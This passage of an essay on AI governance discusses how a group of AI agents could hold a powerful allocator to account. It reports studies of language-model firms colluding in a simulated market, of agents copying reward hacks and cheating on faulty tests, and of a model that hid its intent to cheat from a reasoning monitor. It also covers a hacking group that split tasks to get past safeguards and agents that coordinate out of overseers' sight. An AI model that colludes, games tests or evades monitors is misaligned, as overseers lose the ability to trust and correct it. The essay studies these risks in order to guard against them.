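An agent that its operator can copy or replace may have little to lose from sanctions. If the operator can set up a fresh copy under a new name with 5 hours of work, no fine on the old one can set the operator back by more than that. An abuse worth 10 hours of work then leaves the operator better off even if the forum always detects it. Some agents also keep no memory between tasks, so they cannot learn from past punishments. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a set of rules for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, treats sanctions on such agents as a way to contain harm. For example, limiting how many requests an agent can make slows the harm whether or not the agent learns from the limit. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists other restrictions that could work this way, including closing an agent's communication channels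 and removing its access to tools or shared memory.

Containment reduces *G* instead of raising *S*. With a sanction capped at 5 hours and a one-in-five chance of proof, it must limit the agent's gain to 1 hour. The alternative is to sanction the operator. If an operator must deposit 60 hours before its agent can become allocator, it will lose them after a proven abuse even if it replaces the agent. A one-in-five chance of losing 60 hours outweighs a gain of 10 hours, but a deposit of that size also keeps out operators with few hours to spare.

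### Monitoring and graduated sanctions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had long managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and in 1990 she published eight principles that the successful ones had in common. Under these principles, according to *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026), the people affected by the rules help set them, someone monitors both the resource and its users, penalties depend on how serious a breach is, and everyone has an accessible way to settle disputes. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds that the monitors are themselves accountable to the users.

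Under Ostrom's graduated sanctions, the penalty grows with the number of past breaches. The first is little more than a warning, so a wrongly accused agent loses little and a careless one can correct itself. Many models in game theory assume a different punishment, in which players often stop cooperating for good after the first breach. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) explains that this threat works badly when monitors make mistakes. If monitors wrongly accuse each of ten honest agents in 1% of months, the chance of at least one false accusation within a year is about 70%, and a single one would end cooperation permanently.

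Light first penalties do little to deter a first offence. Suppose an agent receives a warning for its first proven abuse, a fine of 20 hours for its second and a fine of 60 hours for its third. If each abuse gains the agent 10 hours and has a one-in-five chance of being proven, only the 60-hour fine is large enough to deter by itself, although an agent that plans ahead will also count the higher fines it risks later. Escalating penalties can work well against repeated small abuses, but they do not stop an allocator that can seize all 1,000 hours at once and then ignore the forum.

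A fixed limit may work better than a penalty against abuse on that scale. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested a limit in a game in which four AI agents took money from a shared pool. One agent moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. In one version it could take at most $30 a round, like the others, and in the other version it had no limit. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the agents earned $271 each on average with the limit and $238 without it. The paper likens the limit to a graduated sanction, but the limit removes an option instead of punishing its use, so nobody has to detect abuse, provided the dominant agent cannot lift the limit.

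A designer can't just raise *S* until the inequality holds, because heavier penalties can make outcomes worse. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated agents that shared a limited resource and paid a penalty for hoarding, and reports that interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of the settings. But among 50 agents that could see some system-wide figures, quadrupling the penalty raised the average reward from 178 to 240 when the system also redistributed part of the resource, and lowered it from 165 to 4 when it did not.

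### Rules as a public graph

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) applies Ostrom's ideas to AI agents that may have hidden goals and may ignore their instructions. It places the rules outside the agents, in a public "governance graph", instead of trying to make the agents want to obey.

Each point in the graph is a standing that an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. Arrows show how that standing can change and under what conditions. A public file called the manifest sets out the rules. One program, the Oracle, checks the agents' observable behaviour for breaches, and another, the Controller, changes their standing and imposes penalties. The Controller can make only the changes that the manifest allows, and it records each one in a log that nobody can rewrite.

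Each rule specifies who must or must not do what, under which conditions, and what happens if the rule is broken. Instructions in an agent's prompt usually don't specify a consequence, so compliance depends on the agent's willingness to follow them. In human institutions, guilt and concern for reputation also encourage people to comply. Pierucci and colleagues doubt that AI agents reliably have anything similar, and their rules rely on formal penalties alone.

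A designer has to choose how detailed to make the graph. With only two standings, active and suspended, a minor pricing oddity brings the same penalty as a cartel. Each extra standing allows a more proportionate response but needs more settings. The simplest graph needs about three, one with a warning stage needs nine, and one that also has fines needs at least eighteen. Pierucci and colleagues accept that immediate suspension may be better than slow escalation where harm is quick and irreversible, as it can be when agents moderate online content.

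They also argue that this approach scales well. To check that agents will behave well together, an inspector would have to examine 45 pairs for ten agents and 4,950 for a hundred. The graph stays the same size however many agents it governs, so designers need to verify it only once. They offer a proof that no agent will break the rules alone if the sanction exceeds the most that any agent could gain by doing so.

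This proof does not account for collusion, in which agents break the rules together and each may gain more than it could alone. It also assumes that every breach leads to a sanction. If the Oracle catches only one breach in five, the sanction must be more than five times the gain to deter breaches.

### A market under three sets of rules

A companion paper, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), accounts for the chance of detection and tests the graph in a simulated market. Each round, two firms, each run by a language model, decided how much to make of two products. The more they produced in total, the lower the price. The firms could not message each other, but they saw past prices, quantities and market shares, and they kept notes on their plans. In earlier work with the same kind of market, such firms had learned to divide it, with each dominating one product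 and facing little competition.

The experiment compared three sets of rules. In the first, the firms simply maximised profit. In the second, their prompts banned collusion and mentioned possible monitoring, but there were no penalties. In the third, a governance graph applied. The Oracle looked for signs of collusion, such as high concentration and each firm's specialisation in one product. The Controller began with a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend the firm. Two rounds of improved behaviour earned a credit that reduced the penalty.

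Suppose a firm would make 80 in a round by competing and 100 by colluding. A 35% fine would cost the firm 35, so collusion stops paying once the Oracle catches it at least 57% of the time. At the 100% rate, the Oracle only needs to catch it 20% of the time.

The researchers tested each set of rules in 90 runs, split evenly among six pairings of models. They paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with copies of themselves and with each other. They graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by comparing concentration and specialisation with the levels expected from two firms competing independently.

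| Result | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level of collusion | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph reduced collusion in all six line-ups. The written ban made little difference overall, and with two copies of GPT-5 Mini the average collusion level was higher under the ban (3.60) than with no rules (2.93).

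The threat of penalties was rarely enough by itself. The Controller issued at least one warning, fine or suspension in 81 of the 90 runs under the graph, for a total of 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. One firm run by GPT-5 Mini had paid $3,028 in penalties by round 25 without a single clean round. Under the graph, 48% of runs showed only mild collusion, but no run reached level 0.

Some of the improvement may come from advice rather than penalties. Under the graph, each firm received a notice every round telling it to spread its production across both products. The Oracle also checked for much the same signs the researchers later used to grade collusion, so a firm that learned to stay just under the thresholds would look well behaved. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds and that a market with two firms is a narrow test.

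The experiment has a larger limitation as a test of how to control powerful agents. The two firms were about equally strong, and neither could alter the manifest, disable the Oracle or refuse to pay. The results are good evidence that enforced penalties work better than instructions, but they don't show who could enforce penalties on an agent that controls the system.

### Törnberg's institutions for AI scientists

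Software can measure a firm's market share, but some decisions call for judgment, such as whether a scientific paper deserves publication. If AI agents make these decisions, they become the authority that others need to hold to account. Törnberg developed his November 2026 proposal around this case.

Under this proposal, editors keep their authority only while they perform well, record their reasons and face independent appeals. The system records which model produced each contribution, but operators are responsible for their agents because an operator's identity persists. An operator whose agent abuses its position therefore can't escape the consequences by starting a new copy.

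The other principles are meant to keep judgments honest and ensure that enough checking gets done. Operators earn credits for adequate reviews and editorial decisions and spend them to submit papers, so those who submit must also review or edit. Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and record their views before seeing anyone else's. The journal judges whether a finding is sound separately from how much attention it deserves, which makes it harder for an editor to exclude good work on an unfashionable topic. Publication is provisional, and agents earn rewards for replicating or challenging earlier results. Humans set the research goals and decide which risks are acceptable, while agents choose how to pursue those goals.

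A lot depends on how the system measures an editor's performance. If it rewards editors for agreeing with each other, an editor will lose points when it is right and the others are wrong, and the established group will mostly promote agents that think as it does. Törnberg warns that performance measures can encourage such conformity, that credits may reward superficial reviews, and that an appeal may repeat the original bias unless it is independent. Testing editors on papers with known errors would be better, because the right answer does not depend on their colleagues' opinions.

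Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, a not-for-profit scientific journal that AI research agents use through a programming interface. It implements five of his seven principles: credits for reviewing, accountable editors, the separation of soundness from significance, varied reviewers, and correction after publication. Its rules are in a constitution that agents can read directly, and a public log records activities and decisions.

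Törnberg also proposes testing such rules on matched populations of agents. The effect of a rule is hard to isolate in human societies, because societies with different rules also have different people, resources and histories. With AI agents, researchers can give copies of the same agents the same tasks and resources, and change only the rules. One population might choose its editors by performance and another by some other method. Each would work on problems with known solutions and on papers with planted errors, and researchers would also check whether the agents kept to their authorised goals and resisted unauthorised coordination. Törnberg wants separate scores for what a population achieves and how well it stays within its mandate, because a rule might improve one and damage the other. Such experiments can test whether agents pursue the goals that people set, but not whether those goals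 are legitimate.

The simulated market was a small experiment of this kind, testing the same models under three sets of rules. *AgentCity* (2026) describes a larger one, in which agents share a limited pool of resources and produce goods together. Its designers add Ostrom's conditions step by step to find out which improve cooperation and output. Results from one generation of models may not hold for the next, so researchers would have to repeat the tests as agents become more capable.

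### The iron law of oligarchy

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels argued that even organisations with strong democratic principles end up under the control of a few. He had studied Europe's socialist parties, which campaigned for equality but depended on small groups of long-serving leaders. Leaders know more than the members, control appointments and gather loyal supporters, while members have few means to monitor or punish them. Michels called this tendency the iron law of oligarchy.

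If he was right, overseers will become another elite. Suppose the allocator diverts 120 hours a year and a panel of three agents decides cases by majority. The allocator can give 30 hours to each of two panel members, keep 60 for itself and win every case. The chance of a sanction then falls to zero, however large the sanction would be. A second panel could watch the first, but it would need oversight too.

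One reply is to separate the functions of government. In *AgentCity*, agents make the rules, software carries them out and humans settle disputes, so no single group controls the whole process. The separation is weaker than it looks if one operator runs six of the ten agents and can write the rules, or if the people who maintain the software can change what it does. Human judges may also have too many cases. The simulated markets produced 742 warnings, fines and suspensions in 90 runs with only two firms each. If firms appealed against a tenth of them and each appeal took half an hour, a judge would need 37 hours to hear them. With thousands of agents, judges would have to rely on summaries, and whoever prepared the summaries would gain much of the judges' power.

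Another reply is mutual oversight, in which those who judge must also answer to others. Cranefield and Oren cite ancient Athens, where elected officials had to justify their conduct to the assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. An official who failed could face a jury trial and even exile or death. Ostrom's monitors likewise answer to the users of the resource. Mutual oversight fails when overseers gain more from each other's silence than from exposing abuse. Each of the two bribed panel members would lose 30 hours a year by reporting the other. A reward of more than 30 hours might persuade one of them to report the other, just as leniency for the first firm to confess helps to break up cartels. But the reward has to come from someone outside the deal, and large rewards also encourage false accusations.

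The most radical reply is to have no special class of overseers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) bases its model on the case of Cephu, an accomplished hunter in a Central African band who broke its rules on a shared hunt. Any member of the band, including those of the lowest status, could punish him in ordinary dealings, and the punishment ended when he rejoined the group. In the AI version, any agent that sees a breach can report it. Once someone has verified the breach, every agent that deals with the offender restricts those dealings in proportion to the offence, and lifts the restrictions when the offender has made amends.

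Distributed sanctions can be heavy enough to deter abuse. Suppose an allocator would gain 10 hours from an abuse that has a one-in-five chance of being proved. To deter it, the nine other agents need to impose a total loss of more than 50 hours when abuse is proved. If each withdraws dealings worth 6 hours, the allocator loses 54. But if one agent carries on as usual, the loss falls to 48, which is too little to deter the abuse. The allocator therefore needs to persuade only one agent, and those that depend on it most will be the easiest to persuade.

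An agent can also express disapproval without withdrawing anything, as when a subagent objects to a request from its directing agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that language models may respond to disapproval because they learn from human writing, but says it is unknown whether disapproval changes their later behaviour. A directing agent that can start new subagents may also replace the one that objects. Someone must also verify each breach before the others act on it, which gives the verifier some of the power the scheme was meant to spread. Cephu's band was small enough for its members to see for themselves what he had done, but the ten agents rely on a log kept by the allocator to learn how it divided the hours.

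## The case for transparency

Publishing the allocator's log makes it harder to falsify. Suppose the allocator takes 110 hours for itself instead of 100 and gives one agent 90 to make up the difference. If it reports to each agent privately, it can tell that agent that a fault left only 900 hours to share. But if it has to publish every grant, the entries must add up to 1,000, so it must either show its own 110 hours or overstate another agent's grant, which that agent will notice.

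The trick still works if the agent in the false entry is an accomplice or doesn't exist, so the others also need to know each agent's identity. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes the general problem as information asymmetry, in which whoever delegates a task knows less about it than the agent that carries it out. Monitoring is a standard remedy when the agent is a person, but Kolt doubts it will work as well on AI agents, which act at great speed and scale and often make decisions that people can't interpret.

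### Four things to make visible

Transparency can show others who an agent is, what it does, why it does it, and what it controls or who its allies are. Each kind of information exposes different abuses.

| What is visible | Who most needs to see it | Abuse it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, including the operator | Everyone who votes or deals with the agent | One operator posing as several, or returning under a new name after a sanction |
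| Actions, such as grants and votes | Peers, who can check the entries that concern them | Diverted hours and broken rules |
| Reasons for each decision | A forum with time to question them | Favouritism behind a decision that looks defensible |
| Holdings and alliances | A forum, and the public once they are large | Control spread over many small accounts, or votes traded for hours |

An allocator may grant an agent 150 hours because the agent has a long queue of work, or in exchange for a promised vote. The log entry is the same in both cases. A forum can ask how long the queue was and whether other agents with similar queues received as much. Most peers would not have time to do this.

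An operator's combined holdings are easy to miss because each one may look small on its own, as when one operator runs six of ten equal agents. Financial regulators face the same problem. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can add up what each one holds across accounts and brokers.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

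That example comes from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which sets out three ways to find out where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. The paper focuses on agents that a company, the deployer, runs as a service for its users, because the deployer can already see their inputs and outputs.

An agent identifier shows that an AI agent took part in an interaction. It might be a watermark in an image or a line in the request that an agent sends to a bank's software. A designer has to decide which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it also shows which agent was involved. An identifier can also link to an "agent card" with details such as the agent's goals and permissions, the results of safety tests, and the names of its user, developer and deployer. If several people report the same agent for fraud, a regulator can use the card to find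 the deployer and ask it to shut the agent down.

Real-time monitoring checks behaviour as it happens, so the deployer can step in. It doesn't require keeping a record. A messaging service, for example, can delete harmful messages automatically without storing the rest. Because each decision has to be immediate, real-time monitoring works best for clear rules, such as limits on spending or on the tools an agent may use.

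Two of the proposed uses directly address concentrated power. A monitor could flag an agent that gains a lot of influence, for instance by making very large transactions, using large amounts of computing power or running many subagents. The deployer could then pause the activity until the user confirms it, as a bank does with a suspicious payment. Influence magnifies the effect of any failure, even though it isn't harmful in itself, and a pause only works while the deployer can still stop the agent.

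A monitor could also combine information about several agents, since a group can misbehave even when no single member appears to. For example, prices that move together may be a sign of collusion. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how a hacking group got past Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 by dividing its campaign into tasks that each looked harmless and giving them to different agents. Anderson concludes that a group of agents may be hard to monitor even if each member is easy to monitor.

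Activity logs record some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. They can reveal harm that builds up slowly, such as bias in an agent's hiring decisions over several years. Investigators may need logs to be kept after an agent is no longer in use, and may have to combine the logs of two agents if one continues the other's work. More detailed logs are more useful, but they cost more to store and analyse and intrude more on users' privacy.

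Some users run agents without a deployer, so Chan and colleagues suggest two other places to apply these transparency measures. Companies that rent out computing power could ask large customers for proof that their agents carry identifiers, and banks and other services could refuse requests from agents without them. However, these services might miss an agent that passes for human by operating a website the way a person does.

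### Registries since 2024

Much of the later work concerns identity. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five systems for finding and identifying agents. The systems range from a central registry and a Microsoft corporate directory to "agent cards" that agents publish about themselves. One of the five, NANDA, lets others verify facts about an agent cryptographically while protecting its privacy.

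*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national registry of legal entities through which AI agents would do business. The registry would list each entity's owners and public keys. An agent would sign its requests with a matching private key, and the other party could check the signature against the registry in milliseconds. This would show which operator is behind each of the ten agents' votes, provided the registry also identified operators that own several entities through intermediaries.

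The European Union requires registration only for listed kinds of high-risk AI systems, which, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*, probably leaves out most agents. The EU register also does not link a system's actions to its entry. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no technical standard covers the whole process of delegation, in which a person may hand a task to an agent that hands parts of it to others. A forum that finds a fault at the end of such a chain may be unable to trace it back to anyone.

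### The monitor's own power

Whoever collects this information gains power from it. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of people's activities, information about the agents will amount to information about their users, and it may be easier to collect. Governments or deployers could abuse it for surveillance. Since a handful of companies provide most computing power, monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. If important services accepted only agents from certified deployers, users would have to choose one of those deployers, however intrusive its logging was.

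The ten agents face the same risk on a small scale. A monitor that reads every message can identify which agents are planning to vote the allocator out. An allocator that diverts 120 hours a year could offer many of those hours in exchange for a list of those agents.

Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both how much detail a party can see and how many records it can open. A regulator might normally receive only totals, and have to give a third party a strong reason before seeing records that identify a user. Users could place their data with a trust that decides on their behalf. Independent bodies could issue identifiers for free, as the non-profit Let's Encrypt does with website security certificates, so that nobody would need a large deployer to obtain one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) prefers unique identifiers that agents generate cryptographically, without a central issuer, and allows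 for agents that disclose only some of their attributes. Removing the central issuer takes away its power, but also makes it easier for one operator to create many identities unless something else ties them to a person or company.

### When everyone knows that everyone knows

A forum that receives a secret report can act on it without anyone else's help. The other agents can only act together, so they need to know about each other as well as about the allocator. Wei Dai blamed selfishness when citizens who all hate a dictator do nothing, but even citizens who want to take part may stay at home if they don't know how many others would join them.

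Suppose six votes are enough to remove the allocator. Each agent that votes for a successful removal gains 20 hours, and each that votes for a failed one loses 30 in retaliation. An agent should vote for removal only if the chance of success is above 60%. All nine other agents object to the allocator, but each knows only its own view and thinks any other agent is as likely to object as not. An objector needs at least five of the other eight to object too. It puts the chance of that at 36%, so none of the nine votes for removal.

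Now suppose someone polls the agents and sends each of them the result separately, without telling them that the others have received it. Each agent now knows that all nine object, but it believes the others don't know this, so it expects them to stay quiet and stays quiet too. Telling each agent that the others have also seen the result doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agent may still doubt whether the others know that it has seen the result. If it thinks they expect it to stay quiet, it will expect them to stay quiet too.

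If someone announces the result at a meeting of all ten, all these doubts disappear. Everyone knows that all nine object, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, which philosophers and economists call common knowledge. Each agent can now expect nine votes for removal, so voting is safe.

Public transparency can restrain a ruler even when it reveals nothing new. The agents may all have suspected that the allocator was diverting hours. Once the figures are in a log that everyone knows everyone reads, each agent can count on the others to have drawn the same conclusion. For the same reason, a ruler may tolerate private complaints but not public meetings. Rulers can also exploit common knowledge. An allocator that makes each agent praise it in front of the others gives each one reason to think it is alone in objecting.

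Common knowledge makes a revolt possible, but not certain. If each agent expects the others to back out, each is right to do nothing, so a fixed date for a vote helps. Agents can also send pledges to a trusted party that publishes them only once it has six. An agent can then pledge safely even if it thinks success is unlikely, because nothing happens until six have pledged. But the trusted party might show the list to the allocator.

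AI agents may need less help than people do to discover that others share their objections. If nine agents run the same model and see the same log, each could infer from its own objection that the others object too. An allocator might not be able to stop them from coordinating just by blocking their messages. But they could use the same inference to coordinate against the people they work for.

### Published prices in Denmark

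Information that helps agents act together against a ruler can also help them act together against everyone else. In October 1993, the Danish competition authority decided to publish the prices builders actually paid for ready-mixed concrete. The few firms that dominated the industry published list prices but gave individual customers confidential discounts, which averaged more than a quarter of the list price. The authority expected that if buyers could see each firm's actual prices, they would shop around and prices would fall.

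Prices rose instead. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) examined the authority's figures from 18 production sites in three regions. Within a year of the first publication, average prices for the two grades of concrete it covered had risen by 15–20%, while inflation was 1–2%. Four plants that together served nearly the whole market around Aarhus raised their prices by 20–25% between April and July 1994. Their prices had differed from the average by up to 30% before that, but by the end they differed by about 2–4%, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

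A cartel is hard to sustain if its members can secretly undercut each other. Suppose a firm earns 100 a round while all firms keep prices high, 150 while it secretly undercuts the others, and 80 once they notice and start a price war. Over twelve rounds, a firm that undercuts the others for four rounds before they notice gains 200 and then loses 160, compared with keeping its price high. If they would notice after three rounds, it would gain 150 and lose 180, so it keeps its price high. Firms can keep prices high this way without an agreement, as long as each can see what the others charge.

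The Danish firms could not easily have produced this information themselves. Albaek and colleagues point out that a firm giving secret discounts also has reason to lie about them to a trade association. The authority collected actual invoices, so its figures were reliable and therefore useful to would-be colluders as well as buyers.

Other explanations fit less well. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level, and the plants had plenty of spare capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly changed, and cement became cheaper. Prices also rose much less around Copenhagen, where the authority published figures for only half the sites, so firms learned less about their rivals. The study's main weakness is that it had no prices from before the scheme or from regions outside it. The authority stopped publishing the figures in December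 1996.

The simulated firms that learned to divide a market between them could also see each other's past prices and quantities. A public record of votes might similarly help the ten agents collude. If the allocator bribes two of the three panel members that judge it, an open vote lets it check whether they kept their side of the bargain. With a secret ballot, either of them could take the bribe and still vote to convict. If the panel then convicts, the allocator knows that at least one of them betrayed it, but not which. However, a secret ballot also prevents anyone from holding panel members to account for their votes.

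### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also learn bad behaviour from what they see. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents in total. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to bypass tests or write code to fit a particular one, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke either prohibition to pass the faulty test.

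In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of code their teammates had submitted. An automatic check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most. The results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
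|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

The AI reviewer in the last row rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that saw them cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as a sign that the system permits cheating, and that they learn how to cheat from any cheat they see. The evidence supports both explanations. Agents were much more likely to copy identical code when it was labelled as accepted, and many copied even a rejected cheat, perhaps because it was the only code they had seen that passed.

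In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, without an example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Transparency about how the judge decides can thus encourage agents to satisfy the judge instead of doing the job.

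Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours but no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating doesn't always persist. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record.

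Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by warning their teammates. When agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 cheated if nobody objected, 12 if one teammate posted a warning in the team chat, and 2 if two did. Warnings were less effective once the system had accepted the cheat without punishing it, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning.

It is uncertain how far this applies to other agents, because about four fifths of the agents ran the same model, all the tasks were of one kind, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A separate case suggests that the problem isn't confined to one company's models. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical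 proofs. The system automatically added every proof it accepted to a shared library, and agents that searched the library for good techniques found fraudulent ones.

Hiding agents from one another does not guarantee that they won't collude. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents coordinated even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for those tests, so the incident is evidence of what agents may do unobserved but doesn't show that they can evade a working monitor.

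### What visible reasoning reveals

Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. This gives a forum an unusual opportunity to read an agent's reasons as the agent forms them, instead of relying on an explanation afterwards. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argued that developers could use this reasoning to look for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but cautioned that the method would miss some cases.

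Monitoring AI systems is becoming less reliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

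*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. The best of the earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten work could also plan how to favour an ally without leaving any sign of the plan in its written reasoning.

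AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were instructed to do this, the tests don't show how often models hide things without being told to.

Models will probably keep getting harder to monitor through their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that improvements in a model's basic training, and some changes in its design, help it to reason without writing. Later stages of training can give it more control over what it writes. OpenAI regards its measures of these abilities as imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

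Punishing agents for what their reasoning reveals may make this worse. Vaid recounts a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model partly with a monitor that read its reasoning. Under strong pressure to score well, the model kept cheating but stopped writing that it intended to. A forum that wants honest reasons may therefore do better to treat them as leads for investigation and base any sanction on what the agent did. It should also check stated reasons against other evidence. For example, if the allocator explains a grant by the length of an agent's queue, the forum can check how long the queue was.

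### Who should see what

Making agents visible to a forum above them has different effects from making them visible to their peers. The Danish authority could have kept the invoices to itself and used them to look for collusion. It could also have published regional averages without naming firms, though this hides little in a small market. If there are only two firms, each can work out the other's exact price from the average and its own price. With four firms, each learns only the average of the other three, so a single firm that undercuts the rest is harder to identify.

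Vaid's results support the same conclusion for AI agents that share their work. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes tests the agents can't see. Vaid also recommends that honest agents be able to warn the team before work is accepted and to get an acceptance reversed later. Removing rejected cheating attempts from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested this yet. A forum could announce that an agent cheated and what it lost as a result, without revealing the method.

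But the allocator's conduct has to be visible to everyone. If only a forum sees the log, the other nine agents can't check their entries or learn that they all object, and the allocator has to win over only the forum. How much an agent discloses should therefore depend on how much power it has. The ten agents might publish everything the allocator does in office, and the holdings of any operator with more than 200 hours, while keeping smaller agents' affairs private unless the forum has a reason to look.

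Weak agents need privacy more than strong ones do, although it also shields bribed panel members and secret cartels. The allocator can withstand publicity as long as it controls the hours, but an agent with 70 hours may not survive if it displeases the allocator. If every message is public, the allocator will see an alliance forming when it has two members and can cut their hours before it has six. Secret ballots, sealed pledges and private messages give the weaker agents time to organise. A forum could still open private messages if an independent party approved the request, and it could publish how many requests it made so that the agents would notice if it began to read everything.

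## The case for upward mobility

Secret ballots and sealed pledges help weak agents remove an allocator, but only if another agent can replace it. Upward mobility supplies the replacements, and it can check power in three ways. An incumbent that others can replace has a reason to behave well even before anyone challenges it. Able newcomers build up their own resources and become rival centres of power. And agents that might rise have more to lose if the rules collapse, so they have more reason to uphold them.

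### The threat of replacement

In *Contestable Markets*, Baumol (1982) calls a market contestable if firms can enter it freely and leave it without cost. If the existing firm charges too much, a newcomer can undercut it slightly, collect a profit and leave before the old firm responds. Any excess profit or waste creates this opportunity, so in the long run even a monopolist in such a market earns no more than a normal return. A company that sells an AI agent faces a similar threat if its customers can easily switch to a competitor's.

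If this works for power as well as for prices, one allocator could hold its post for years without abusing it, and the ten agents would avoid the disruption of frequent handovers. But Baumol treats perfect contestability as a benchmark that real markets rarely, if ever, meet. It requires free entry, which means that the newcomer is at no disadvantage in methods or perceived quality and can judge its prospects by the incumbent's current prices. It also requires free exit, which means that the newcomer can recover whatever it spent on entering.

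A bid for the allocator's post might take a challenger 30 hours of preparation that it can't recover. If the winner is sure of a twelve-month term, the sitting allocator can divert up to 2.5 hours a month before a challenge is worth the effort. If the winner can count on only three months before the old allocator returns, that limit rises to 10 hours a month. If the allocator can stop diverting hours as soon as a rival appears, win the vote and then start again, a challenge is never worth the effort, however many hours the allocator diverts.

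To counter this kind of retaliation, Baumol and Lee (1991) suggest in *Contestable Markets, Trade, and Development* that newcomers sign contracts with customers in advance, so that the incumbent's price cut comes too late. The agents could likewise bind themselves to support a challenger once six have pledged their votes, whatever the allocator then promises. They would still have to protect the challenger's hours, because an allocator can withhold resources from a rival in a way that few firms can.

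Economists disagree about how much small barriers matter. Baumol and Lee report one argument that slight imperfections can lead to large departures from good behaviour, and a series of studies in which they had little effect. Both can happen with the allocator. The amount it can safely divert rises in proportion to the cost of a challenge, but there is no limit if the allocator can respond before the vote. Evidence from real markets is also mixed. Several studies found ocean freight highly contestable, but American air travel proved considerably less contestable than people had thought when the government deregulated it.

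Baumol and Lee suggest that where nobody can credibly challenge an incumbent, regulators should hold it to the limits that competition would have set. For the ten agents, a forum could forbid the allocator to keep more hours in return for its work than an equally able agent would accept for the same work.

### Rival centres of power

Growth can restore a balance of power if it goes to the weaker agents. If an allocator holds 550 of the 1,000 hours and the others receive all of the next 200, its share falls from 55% to 46% and an alliance can restrain it again. Upward mobility helps steer growth toward weaker agents, and so strengthens the middle ranks that an alliance needs.

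The size of the system limits how many rivals it can support. In Baumol and Lee's example, a firm is most efficient when it produces 10 million units a year. A closed market of 30 million units has room for three such firms, and a world market of 100 million has room for ten. If an agent needs 250 hours a month to coordinate others competently, the ten agents can support at most four coordinators, and only if nobody else does any work.

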